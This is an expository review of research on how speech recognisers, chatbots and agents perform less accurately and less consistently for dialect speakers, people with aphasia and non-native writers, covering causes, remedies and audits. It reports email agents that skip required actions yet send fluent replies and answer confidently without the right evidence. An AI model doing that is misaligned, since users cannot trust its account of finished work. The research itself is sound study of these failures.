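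The rate of invented text was 1.7 percent for speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent for the others. When the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and background, the rates were 1.8 and 1.1 percent. Pauses seem to be part of the reason. Recordings of people with aphasia contained no speech for 41 percent of their length on average, compared with 15 percent for the other group, and invented text was more common in recordings with longer silences. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that non-native speakers and very old people, who may also pause more, could face a similar risk, but they did not test this.

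This study's two runs make it possible to partly separate erratic failures from consistent ones. The 312 transcripts came from 187 recordings, so 125 recordings must have led to invented text in both runs and 62 in only one. If chance alone had decided which recordings failed, only about two would have failed twice. The risk was concentrated in particular recordings, although the invented words were unpredictable. The method missed any inventions that were identical in both runs. The published totals combine the two groups, so they don't show whether failures were less repeatable for people with aphasia.

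By December 2023, after an update, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings, but nine of those 12 came from speakers with aphasia. The researchers found no comparable inventions when they sent the 187 recordings to five other companies' services. That comparison favours the other services, because Whisper had already failed on all 187 recordings.

*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, tested six services on 6,185 recordings, which were fewer but longer than those in the 2024 study. Average word error rates were 7 percent for speakers without aphasia, 13 percent for those with fluent aphasia and 21 percent for those with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words. The researchers confirmed 56 inventions, all by Whisper, 53 of them in recordings of speakers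 with aphasia. Inventions affected at least 1.2 percent of those speakers' recordings and 0.2 percent of the others', a much larger relative gap than in word error rates.

The same data show that a higher error rate does not always mean more invented text. After adjusting for education, pauses and other differences, Mei and colleagues found that word error rates were about 5 points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, but Whisper did not invent text significantly more often for them.

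The transcripts in this follow-up date from October 2023, and newer work on text that Whisper invents mostly uses audio without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 87 percent of such clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a figure of 40 percent from another test, so the rate depends heavily on the sounds. Neither figure compares groups of speakers. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) tested a modified version of Whisper on the aphasia recordings for which Whisper had invented text. The modified version invented nothing harmful but got stuck in loops on ten of the recordings.

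### A shopping agent used by real people

Agents take further steps after receiving a request. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete online shopping tasks by typing to a GPT-4o agent. In one task, the user wanted to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that worked with Google Home. If no such keyboard was available, the user wanted to exchange only the thermostat.

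The researchers chose 18 tasks of varying difficulty, and each participant did four. A task succeeded only if the shop's database ended up in the correct state and the agent had given the user all the required information. The American participants were white people who said they mostly used Standard American English (SAE) and Black people who said they mostly used AAE.

| Age | Success, SAE speakers | Success, AAE speakers | Gap in points |
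|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |

The overall gap was statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The widest gap is the least certain, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points, because only 22 AAE speakers over 55 took part, compared with about 40 people in each of the other groups.

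Success rates for adults under 35 were 46.2 percent in India, 43.7 percent in Nigeria and 43.5 percent in Kenya. The differences between countries were not significant, but groups of 40 people are too small to rule out gaps of several points.

The agent averaged 7.4 actions per conversation with both SAE and AAE speakers. If every action had to be right and each had the same chance of success, per-action success rates of 91 percent with SAE speakers and 88 percent with AAE speakers would produce the whole gap. This is a rough illustration, since some actions only look things up. The most common error was taking the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong model, which happened in 39 percent of tasks with AAE speakers and 25 percent with SAE speakers. The agent also left out a required action in 23 percent of tasks with AAE speakers and 18.5 percent with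 SAE speakers.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human users and attributed 62 percent of the failures to the user, 24 percent to the agent and most of the rest to both. Users sometimes made ambiguous requests or followed only part of their instructions. The researchers did not break these percentages down by dialect. The instructions were in standard English, which participants may have copied, so the study also doesn't establish how much AAE the agent read.

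The design cannot show whether the agent was more erratic with AAE speakers, because each person did each task only once. The variance of right-or-wrong results depends only on the success rate, so it adds no information. Having people repeat a task would create another problem, because they would learn from the first attempt. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current agents are far more capable.

### What simulated users miss

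Many tests of agents save money by having a language model play the user, as Laban and Hayashi did in their study of instructions given in pieces. Seshadri and colleagues measured how well this predicts results with real people. They sorted the 18 tasks into six levels by how many times out of five the agent had succeeded with a simulated user. At each level they took the absolute difference between the success rates with real and simulated users, then averaged these differences. An average of 0 means that simulated users predict the results perfectly.

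| Users aged 18–34 | Average prediction error in points |
|---|---|
| SAE speakers, United States | 13.0 |
| Kenya | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 |
| AAE speakers, United States | 18.9 |
| India | 18.9 |

Across all ages, the error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 20.3 points for speakers of African American English (AAE). Simulated users succeeded on half of the tasks overall, which is almost exactly the average success rate for SAE speakers but 11 points above the average for AAE speakers. This 11-point gap accounts for about half of the error for AAE speakers.

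Some of the error would occur even if the simulation were perfect. Each group in the table had only about 27 conversations per difficulty level, so chance would contribute around 5 points. The researchers also defined the hardest tasks as those that simulated users had failed five times out of five. Simulated users would probably succeed on some of those tasks if they tried again, just as American participants did in 31 percent of their attempts. Repeating the simulation would give a baseline for this effect, as repeating a prompt does for flip rates.

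The simulated users also behaved differently from people. They used polite expressions such as "please" in 39 percent of their messages, compared with 20 percent for human users, and asked questions about twice as often. Telling them to be less polite reduced the prediction error by 4.9 points for AAE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but raised it by 2.4 for SAE speakers. Giving them an Indian name and city improved predictions for India, but the same approach made predictions for Kenya 8.6 points worse. A developer who tests an agent only on simulated users could therefore miss a gap between real groups, and no single change to the simulation fixes this for everyone.

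### Email agents that leave work undone

*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, October 2026) used newer models and more controlled wording. The researchers rewrote requests to email assistants in different styles, including indirect requests that hint at what the user wants instead of asking for it, then checked that the meaning had stayed the same. A program produced four varieties of English by applying their grammatical rules as often as possible, which exaggerates how people write.

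The table shows GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate on three tests with the original requests, and the change in points for each rewording. In EnronQA, the assistant answers questions about a person's emails. In ToolTalk, it uses software tools over a conversation of about four turns, and in WorkBench it carries out email tasks.

| Request | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
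| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

All four dialects significantly lowered accuracy on EnronQA. On the two agent tests, Singapore English caused significant losses on both, Indian English did so only on ToolTalk, and the other two dialects did so on neither. Indirect requests hurt performance more than most of the dialects did, and formal standard English also caused large losses, so unfamiliar grammar is not the only kind of wording that can make an agent fail. Indirect and formal requests both tend to move the main instruction out of its usual place in the sentence.

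ToolTalk restores the correct state before each turn, so a mistake in one turn cannot affect the next. Even so, a conversation succeeds only if every turn does, so small losses per turn become larger losses per conversation. If turns succeed independently, a fall from 85 to 73 percent per turn would cut the conversation success rate from 52 to 30 percent, which is about what happened with indirect requests.

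The agents mostly failed by doing too little. On ToolTalk, the share of required tool calls that GPT-5.6 Terra made fell by 10 to 11 percentage points when requests were indirect or formal, while its rate of wrong actions did not change significantly. On WorkBench, formal requests raised the share of tasks on which it used no tools from 0.4 to 12.2 percent. These omissions can be hard to notice because the agent may still send a fluent reply.

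EnronQA shows how an early error carries through to the answer. The assistant searches for relevant emails, then answers from the ones it finds. Adding chatter to a request lowered accuracy by 26 points with an old keyword search program, because the right email often dropped out of the top five results, and by only 3 points with a better program. But when Chen and colleagues examined 237 cases in which the better program had missed the right email, GPT-5.6 Terra still answered confidently in 74 percent of them.

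The most capable model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored highest with the original wording, but its scores fell significantly in six of eight combinations of dialect and test, compared with four for GPT-5.4 mini and none for Kimi K2.6. In most of the text-only dialect tests, by contrast, the most capable model had the smallest losses.

The researchers ran every agent task three times but averaged the runs before comparing wordings, so their results show lower success but not whether performance also varied more from run to run. Comparing the individual runs could show this.

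## What causes the extra instability, and what reduces it?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why models serve some groups of users less well and less consistently. The strongest evidence comes from interventions, which are experiments that change only the supposed cause and find that the answers change as a result. Correlations are weaker evidence because something else might explain both the supposed cause and the worse answers. Most of the interventions measured accuracy and not how much repeated answers differ, so they explain the extra mistakes better than the extra instability.

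### Scarce training text

During training, a model predicts each token of a text, and the software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual token more likely. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare information, explains that common phrases and facts produce frequent adjustments in a steady direction, while rare ones produce few, highly varied adjustments that later text often overwrites.

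A model that has seen little text in a dialect or language may never learn to concentrate its probability on one answer. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, two runs give different answers about 10 percent of the time. With three answers at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they differ 62 percent of the time.

Scarce text can also produce consistent mistakes. According to the survey, a model can often score better in training by learning a generic guess than by learning a rare fact. For example, it may guess that anyone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. A common setting called nucleus sampling makes this worse because it keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 90 percent, and may discard the right token for a rare fact. This could help explain why the small Llama model answered "follows" to almost every question in Thai.

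The evidence for this cause is correlational. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) asked three models the same everyday questions in eight languages. Answers in the five languages with the least text on the web agreed with each other less than answers in English, Chinese and Spanish. However, these languages also differ in script, family and translation quality, and the researchers note that eight languages are too few to separate these factors. Training otherwise identical models on different amounts of dialect text would test the cause directly.

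Scarcity of training text is probably not the whole explanation. Elhady and colleagues raised Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on Telugu maths problems from 22 to 45 percent by training it with 1,000 English questions that it translated itself. The training included no new text by Telugu speakers, so the model seems to have already learned enough Telugu to solve many of the problems it had been getting wrong.

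### Tokenizers

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens. Developers fit it to text that is mostly standard, so it may keep "building" whole but cut "buildin'" into three pieces. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared Standard American English (SAE) with other dialects at every stage from the tokenizer to the finished model. Across seven tokenizers, tweets in African American English (AAE) took an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than the same tweets in SAE. Accuracy was lower in AAE than in SAE for every model family tested, including GPT-5.5.

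More tokens do not always go with worse answers, though. Indian and Singaporean English took fewer tokens than SAE, but Pan and colleagues usually found the largest accuracy losses in Singaporean English.

Yang also tested whether the tokenizer's splitting of unfamiliar words causes the accuracy gap. Nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters received questions in both dialects, tokenized first in the usual way and then one character at a time. If the splitting caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk when every word was split into single characters. It widened for five models and narrowed for four, with no significant change overall. The gap in the models' uncertainty at the point where they answered did not change either. According to the paper's introduction, the gap in uncertainty about the question text narrowed, but the detailed results show no consistent change.

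The way a tokenizer splits a question therefore doesn't seem to explain the accuracy gap. But the tokenizer could still have contributed during training, because all nine models learned from text split in the usual way. Testing that would require training new models with a different tokenizer.

### Unfamiliar text

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lin and colleagues found that perplexity was higher for questions written by AAE speakers than for the SAE versions, at 17.5 versus 9.4 for Llama 3.1 70B and 12.5 versus 5.9 for Phi-3 Medium. Pan and colleagues also found higher perplexity in dialect questions, especially in Singaporean English. These findings are correlations, so they don't establish that higher perplexity causes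 the extra instability.

Interventions suggest that unfamiliarity explains only part of the loss. Besides Lin and colleagues' experiment with typos, Yang tried swapping, dropping and inserting letters, changing capitals and translating the questions into other languages. These changes lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 1.2 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for AAE. Yet the altered spelling and capitals raised the models' uncertainty about the next token of the question by 0.22 nats on average, not much less than the 0.29 for AAE. (A nat is a unit of entropy equal to about 1.44 bits.)

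The effect also depends on the dialect feature. Pan and colleagues also ran an intervention, applying one grammatical rule at a time. Moving a prepositional phrase to the front of the sentence lowered accuracy in all three models they tested, but dropping "the" rarely did. Missing articles, which are common in some non-native writing, may therefore do less harm than changes in word order.

Yang's results give little support to the idea that AAE makes models less certain throughout their answers. The models' average uncertainty per token while writing changed by less than 0.03 nats. This is consistent with the large rise in answer entropy that Zhou and colleagues found, because an answer with an explanation may contain hundreds of tokens, and only a few of them determine which option the model chooses.

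Dialect text may also be harder to learn from. For nine models, Yang calculated how training on each text would adjust the model's parameters. The similarity of two adjustments is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Texts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated SAE questions | 0.57 |
| A question and a copy with 5% of its letters swapped | 0.50 |
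| A question and a copy with 15% of its letters dropped | 0.36 |
| A question and its AAE version | 0.35 |

A question and its AAE version would thus adjust the models in less similar ways than two unrelated SAE questions would. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of dialect, because SAE questions of the same type in the original test often begin with identical instructions, which the AAE speakers reworded. Two unrelated SAE questions can therefore share more words than a question and its AAE version. Yang changed some of the instructions, so it is unclear how much this matters. The adjustments are also hypothetical, because Yang did not train any models, and the result is a correlation.

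### Reward models

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with a reward model, a program that scores answers roughly as human raters would. This training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the scores are less reliable for dialect text, the training could reinforce worse answers or leave the probability spread over several answers.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The study then used rules to convert the prompts and answers into AAE, including its pronunciation-based spellings. All 17 models chose the better answer less often in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Some of the new mistakes were serious. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in SAE, one reward model preferred a refusal, but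 when the same exchange was in AAE, it preferred an answer that gave a PIN.

All 17 reward models gave higher scores to the SAE answers than to the same answers converted to AAE. But on 2,365 texts from AAE speakers, paired with SAE versions written by people, nine models scored AAE higher, six scored SAE higher and two showed no significant difference. The converted answers may therefore have scored lower more because the conversion was artificial than because of the dialect itself.

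Yang also found preferences in both directions. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer after an SAE question and after its AAE version. The scores slightly favoured SAE on programming questions and AAE on logic and planning questions. Single words that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than words that appeared only in SAE, such as "calculate" and "regardless". Each word was scored as the answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, so the scores may reflect the words' meanings as well as their dialect.

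If a reward model raises or lowers the scores of all answers to an African American English prompt by the same amount, this may have little effect, because training generally compares answers to the same prompt. Errors in ranking those answers, which Mire and colleagues measured, are a more likely source of harm. Neither study trained a chatbot with the reward models, so the link between these scoring problems and inaccurate or unstable answers is still untested.

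### Guesses about the user

Experiments provide strong evidence that information about the user can change a model's answers. Labelling writers as non-native sharply lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy, and biographies of less-educated foreigners made Claude 3 Opus refuse more questions. Kondapally and colleagues found that when models rated two tweets side by side, naming the tweets' dialects widened the gap in ratings for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. It did not consistently do so when the models rated each tweet alone.

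It is harder to show that a model makes such guesses from the language of a prompt alone. A model processes text in a series of layers, and Resck and colleagues calculated which answer Llama 3.1 8B would have given after each one. In the later layers, at about the point where its answers settled, the model increasingly favoured answers typical of a country associated with the language, such as Mexico for Spanish. The two other models showed a similar pattern. This evidence is a correlation, because the researchers did not block the guess to see whether the answers changed.

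A model's guesses about who is writing could also make its answers unstable. If it treated the same writer as a student in one run and a child in another, it might give very different advice. Testing this would require comparing repeated answers with and without a description of the user.

### Changing the prompt

The cheapest remedy is to add instructions to the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried several on multiple-choice questions, with these results for GPT-4:

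| Added instruction | Accuracy, SAE | Accuracy, AAE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 71.8% | 10.7 |
| Answer as an expert teacher | 83.8% | 75.9% | 7.9 |
| Consider the cultural context | 81.9% | 74.5% | 7.4 |
| Recognise the dialect | 81.7% | 74.8% | 6.9 |
| Several instructions combined | 83.6% | 78.8% | 4.8 |

The combined instructions also reduced GPT-3.5's gap from 6.8 to 2.9 points. They improved average accuracy in both dialects, but Zhou and colleagues did not remeasure answer entropy. Under Wang's rough benchmark, the rise in GPT-4's accuracy on AAE questions would by itself reduce run-to-run variability by about 17 percent. The effect on the tail is unknown because the answers were only right or wrong. Mentioning dialect is also risky, because it made the ratings of tweets more unequal.

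Asking models to think step by step is less dependable. In Lin and colleagues' test, the prompt narrowed the gap between SAE and AAE for five models and widened it for seven. GPT-4o's gap fell from 12 to 4 points, while GPT-4's rose from 7 to 12.

Another idea is to have the model restate a dialect question in standard English before answering. Pan and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues still found significant gaps with this method. It also takes more computation, because the model has to write out the question first, and a model that misunderstands the dialect may answer its own faulty restatement. Translation into English has a similar weakness. When Elhady and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B translate maths problems into English before solving them, its average accuracy rose from 44 to 46 percent, but its accuracy in Swahili fell from 20 to 11 percent. These tests measured average accuracy,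 not the spread or the tail.

### Majority voting

A system can also answer the same question several times and give the user the most common answer. Suppose that there are two options and the model has the same chance p of being right on every question and every attempt. With 11 votes, the majority is right with probability

P = sum over k from 6 to 11 of C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of right votes and C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The table shows the results for one group with 60 percent accuracy per answer and another with 40 percent.

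| | 60% group, one answer | 60% group, 11 votes | 40% group, one answer | 40% group, 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 75% | 40% | 25% |
| Two attempts differ | 48% | 37% | 48% | 37% |
| Two attempts both wrong | 16% | 6% | 36% | 57% |

Answers become steadier for both groups, but the accuracy gap grows from 20 to about 51 points. The second group gets wrong answers more consistently, and its users gain less from asking again. An audit that measured only consistency would show equal improvement for both groups.

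In practice, taking a model's most common answer can widen or narrow the accuracy gap between English and other languages. When Elhady and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5 7B's 32 answers to each maths problem, the gap widened for seven of the ten other languages, including Bengali, and narrowed for Spanish, Russian and Chinese.

Voting can reduce the spread without improving the mean. In the tail, it removes rare bad answers, but when a bad answer is the model's most common one, voting makes users more likely to receive it. Voting also multiplies the compute needed by the number of votes, and it is difficult to apply to essays or advice, where no two answers are identical.

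### Training for agreement across languages

Elhady and colleagues (June 2026) instead trained models to give the same answers in different languages. Their method has four steps:

1. The model translates English maths questions into other languages.
2. It answers each question 32 times in every language.
3. The software combines all the answers and calculates how common each one is.
4. Training rewards each answer with the logarithm of its share, so common answers become more likely.

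For example, an answer that makes up 60 percent of the total gets a reward of −0.5, and one that makes up 5 percent gets −3.0. The method does not require knowing which answer is correct. The table shows accuracy on a separate set of 250 problems.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after | Qwen2.5 14B, before | Qwen2.5 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.6% | 81.8% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
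| Thai | 54.8% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 81.6% |
| Bengali | 30.0% | 54.8% | 37.6% | 65.6% |
| Telugu | 18.2% | 24.0% | 21.8% | 44.6% |
| Swahili | 19.8% | 17.6% | 40.4% | 49.6% |

The mean improved in most languages, and by more in Bengali and Telugu than in English. The 7B model's mean fell by 2.2 points in Swahili, though that equals only five or six problems.

The 7B model's repeated answers also agreed more after training, both within each language and between languages. Voting over 32 answers added 3 points to its average accuracy, down from 7 before training, which also suggests that fewer errors came from chance.

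The training rewarded agreement, so the rise in accuracy is a more useful result than the rise in agreement. Most of the accuracy gain depended on comparing answers across languages. When Elhady and colleagues rewarded the 7B model only for agreeing with its other answers in the same language, average accuracy rose by 5 points instead of about 15. The experiment didn't measure tail quality, since it counted every wrong answer equally. Its problems also had the same numerical answer in every language, so the results may not carry over to questions whose answer depends on where the user lives.

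### Preferring the consensus

Resck and colleagues (May 2026) applied a similar idea to questions about everyday culture. They had a model answer multiple-choice questions in eight languages. If one option was the most common answer and the model chose it in at least two languages, they trained the model to prefer it in every language.

They measured agreement with a version of Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

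If a model's answers in two languages match on 70 percent of questions and chance would produce 40 percent, kappa is 0.5. A model that always picks the same option gets 0, so repeating a default answer isn't counted as agreement. Invalid replies count as disagreements.

| Model | Higher-resource languages, before | Higher-resource languages, after | Lower-resource languages, before | Lower-resource languages, after |
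|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Agreement improved in both groups of languages. The difference between the groups almost disappeared for Gemma and shrank slightly for Llama, but grew slightly for Qwen. The test had only 79 basic questions, so small changes in these differences are uncertain.

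Average accuracy did not improve correspondingly. On a test of cultural knowledge, Llama's accuracy fell from 69.8 to 62.0 percent for the countries in the training data, while the other two models' accuracy changed by less than 3 points. Llama also became worse at following an explicit statement of the user's nationality. A variant with a softer form of consensus recovered most of both losses.

This remedy makes answers differ less between languages, which helps people who switch between them. Resck and colleagues did not test whether repeated answers in one language became more consistent, or whether the worst answers improved.

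### Fine-tuning on paired dialect texts

Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, meaning they trained the finished model further, to give AAE versions of tweets the same ratings it had given the SAE versions. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between dialects shrank on about half of the 12 traits and grew on others. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved, so the overall count is more reliable than the list of traits. When the model rated both versions side by side, the gap shrank on four traits and grew on eight.

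The researchers measured these gaps with Cohen's d, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A change in d can therefore come from a change in the average, the spread, or both. If SAE tweets score 0.3 points higher on average and the standard deviation is 0.6, d is 0.5. If fine-tuning halves the standard deviation without changing the average difference, d doubles to 1. So the fine-tuning may have made some differences more consistent rather than larger.

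The evidence thus shows that average treatment partly improved, but spread and tail quality did not clearly improve. Telling the model to rate both dialects fairly sometimes worked better, but the effect varied with the wording of the instruction and from run to run. Such an instruction could narrow the average gap while an individual's rating still depended on chance.

### Training on the worst-off group

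Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the training data, so a small group has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise the maximum over groups g of L(g)

where L(g) is the average loss for group g. In practice, the software gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses after each step, so the model learns more from the groups it serves worst.

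This can make the overall average worse. Suppose 90 percent of users write in SAE and 10 percent in a dialect, and a developer can train either of two models.

| | Errors, SAE | Errors, dialect | Errors, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the lowest average | 10% | 40% | 13% |
| Model with the best worst-off group | 18% | 22% | 18.4% |

Ordinary training favours the first model. The group method favours the second, which nearly halves the dialect speakers' error rate but almost doubles the SAE writers' rate. The trade-off can be smaller, since a model may be able to improve for one group without getting worse for another.

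The method also requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to, and to measure loss in a way that is fair to all groups. In Yang's tests, the average loss per token was 0.56 nats higher for AAE than for SAE. If developers used that loss directly, AAE could keep the highest weight even after its speakers were getting equally good answers. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would correct this, but that minimum is hard to estimate.

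None of the experiments above used this method, so whether it would make repeated answers steadier for these groups is unknown. It targets the worst-off group's average loss, which can fall while the group's rare, severe failures remain. Developers could target those failures by replacing each group's average loss with the average loss on the worst tenth of its examples. The model would then learn from only a tenth of each group's examples at a time, which is a serious drawback for groups with little data.

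## Why do audits based on averages miss these gaps, and what would find them?

Fairness audits usually compare groups only by an average, such as accuracy or the share of favourable outcomes. They can therefore pass a model whose rare, severe failures mostly affect one group.

### Four averages and a single run

An audit can average over several things, and each kind of average can hide a different gap. The table gives an invented example of each.

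| The audit averages over | Published result | Results behind it |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 88% accuracy | 90% for 950 standard English writers, 50% for 50 dialect speakers |
| Questions within a group | 80% accuracy for both groups | One group: 80% on every topic. The other: 95% on most topics, 20% on the fifth of questions that concern law |
| Repeated runs | Score of 7 for both groups | One group: 7, 7, 7, 7. The other: 9, 9, 9, 1 |
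| Dialects in one category | 78% for "non-standard English", 80% for standard English | 84%, 82% and 68% in three dialects |

An average over all users mostly reflects the largest group. If a developer raised accuracy by 2 points for the 950 standard English writers and lowered it by 30 points for the 50 dialect speakers, overall accuracy would still rise, to 88.4 percent.

Comparing groups solves that problem but not the others. For example, GPT-4o's drop in scores on questions in African American English (AAE) came mostly from planning questions, and scores fell much further for some regional Vietnamese dialects than for others.

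An audit that asks each question only once can't measure how much a model's answers vary between runs. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in ten, a single run misses the problem 90 percent of the time, while ten runs miss it 35 percent of the time. Similarly, an audit that uses only one wording of each question can't measure how much the answers vary with wording.

### New York's impact ratio

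New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to screen job applicants with automated tools only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that score applicants, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio.

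The ratio can't show whether a tool's decisions are stable. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, so the ratio is 1. In one group it picks the same 40 people every time it runs, and in the other it picks a different 40 each time. Selection in the second group depends on luck, but the ratio is 1 on every run. Kondapally and colleagues found this sort of difference when language models rated tweets, with the ratings of AAE tweets changing more between runs. The auditor also doesn't have to compare groups by dialect or first language.

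Using the median also discards information about the tails. Half of each group might score above the median, giving a ratio of 1, even if the employer hires only from the top tenth of applicants and that tenth includes nobody from one group.

Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed it in December 2025 and called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's team found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city agency had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a Comptroller's notice reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It has promised to adopt most of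 the Comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). A newer law requires a study of how such tools affect employees (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 25*, 2026).

### OpenAI's test of first names

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, audited six of OpenAI's own models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. They had the models answer the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations, changing only the user's first name, for example from Mary to John. GPT-4o then judged GPT-4o mini's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity, and average quality did not differ significantly by gender or race.

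The researchers also measured how often pairs of answers fitted a harmful stereotype. One user had asked for simple projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. Suppose that women and men both get education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time. By chance alone, a quarter of the pairs will give education projects to the woman and engineering projects to the man, and another quarter will do the opposite. To remove this effect of chance, the researchers calculated a net rate:

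net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that fit its reverse

In this example, the net rate is 0. On random chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1 percent for every model. The researchers also calculated it separately for 66 tasks, which avoids the problem of averaging over questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2 percent when users asked it to write a story.

The subtraction isolates the effect of a name, but it can also hide erratic treatment. Suppose men always get a balanced list of projects, while women get only education projects half the time and only engineering projects the other half. The pairs would fit the stereotype and its reverse equally often, so the net rate would be 0 even though only the women's answers were unpredictable. Comparing average quality would also miss a group's rare bad answers if better ones offset them.

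The audit could not detect a dialect gap either, because users in every group sent identical text. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses bias related to writing style. A small change in wording could matter more than the name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request for ECE projects, the difference between the two names disappeared.

OpenAI could extend this audit with little extra work. Its researchers already generated answers for two names in each group, and comparing those two answers would give a rough measure of variability within the group. That measure would combine chance with the effect of the name.

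### When the average improves and the tail gets worse

Attempts to reduce bias show how far average and worst-case gaps can diverge. Monjezi and colleagues applied four common bias-reduction methods, each in 40 scenarios, to programs that predict outcomes such as high income or loan default. They measured the average gap as the difference between groups in how often the program predicted a favourable outcome, whether or not the prediction was correct. They measured the worst-case gap as the difference between groups in the largest disadvantage a person could expect because of race, sex or age.

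| Method | Average gap | Worst-case gap | Scenarios in which the worst-case gap shrank significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.03 | 0.20 | 15 of 40 |
| MAAT | 0.07 | 0.08 | 12 of 40 |
| STEALTH | 0.07 | 0.04 | 31 of 40 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.08 | 0.12 | 9 of 40 |

An auditor who looked only at the average gap would choose exponentiated gradient, which left the largest worst-case gap. Across all four methods, average fairness stayed the same or improved in 63 percent of cases, and worst-case discrimination rose significantly in 35 percent. These are separate counts, so they don't show how often both happened together. Even MiniMax-Fairness, which is designed to help the worst-off group, increased worst-case discrimination in 30 percent of cases.

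In one example, a program predicts high incomes, and exponentiated gradient cut its average gap from 0.05 to 0.02. But the largest disadvantage expected in the next 1,000 cases rose from 0.14 to 0.93 for white people and from 0.42 to 0.80 for Black people. The difference between the two groups' worst cases shrank because both had become much worse. An audit should therefore report each group's tail quality as well as the gap between groups.

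These programs worked on tables of personal data, so the 35 percent figure does not carry over to chatbots.

### Equal accuracy but less useful confidence

A model's confidence can also give less warning of mistakes for one group than for another. T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury (2025), in *Fairness Beyond Performance*, studied small language models that predict court decisions. They tested whether the models were more confident in right predictions than in wrong ones, because a lawyer may check only the low-confidence predictions.

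One of their measures pairs every right prediction with every wrong one and gives the percentage of pairs in which the wrong prediction had the higher confidence. The ideal is 0 percent, and confidence unrelated to correctness would give 50 percent. The table shows results for cases from Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The F1 score measures accuracy, giving approvals and dismissals equal weight.

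| Cases | F1 score | Pairs in which the wrong prediction had higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
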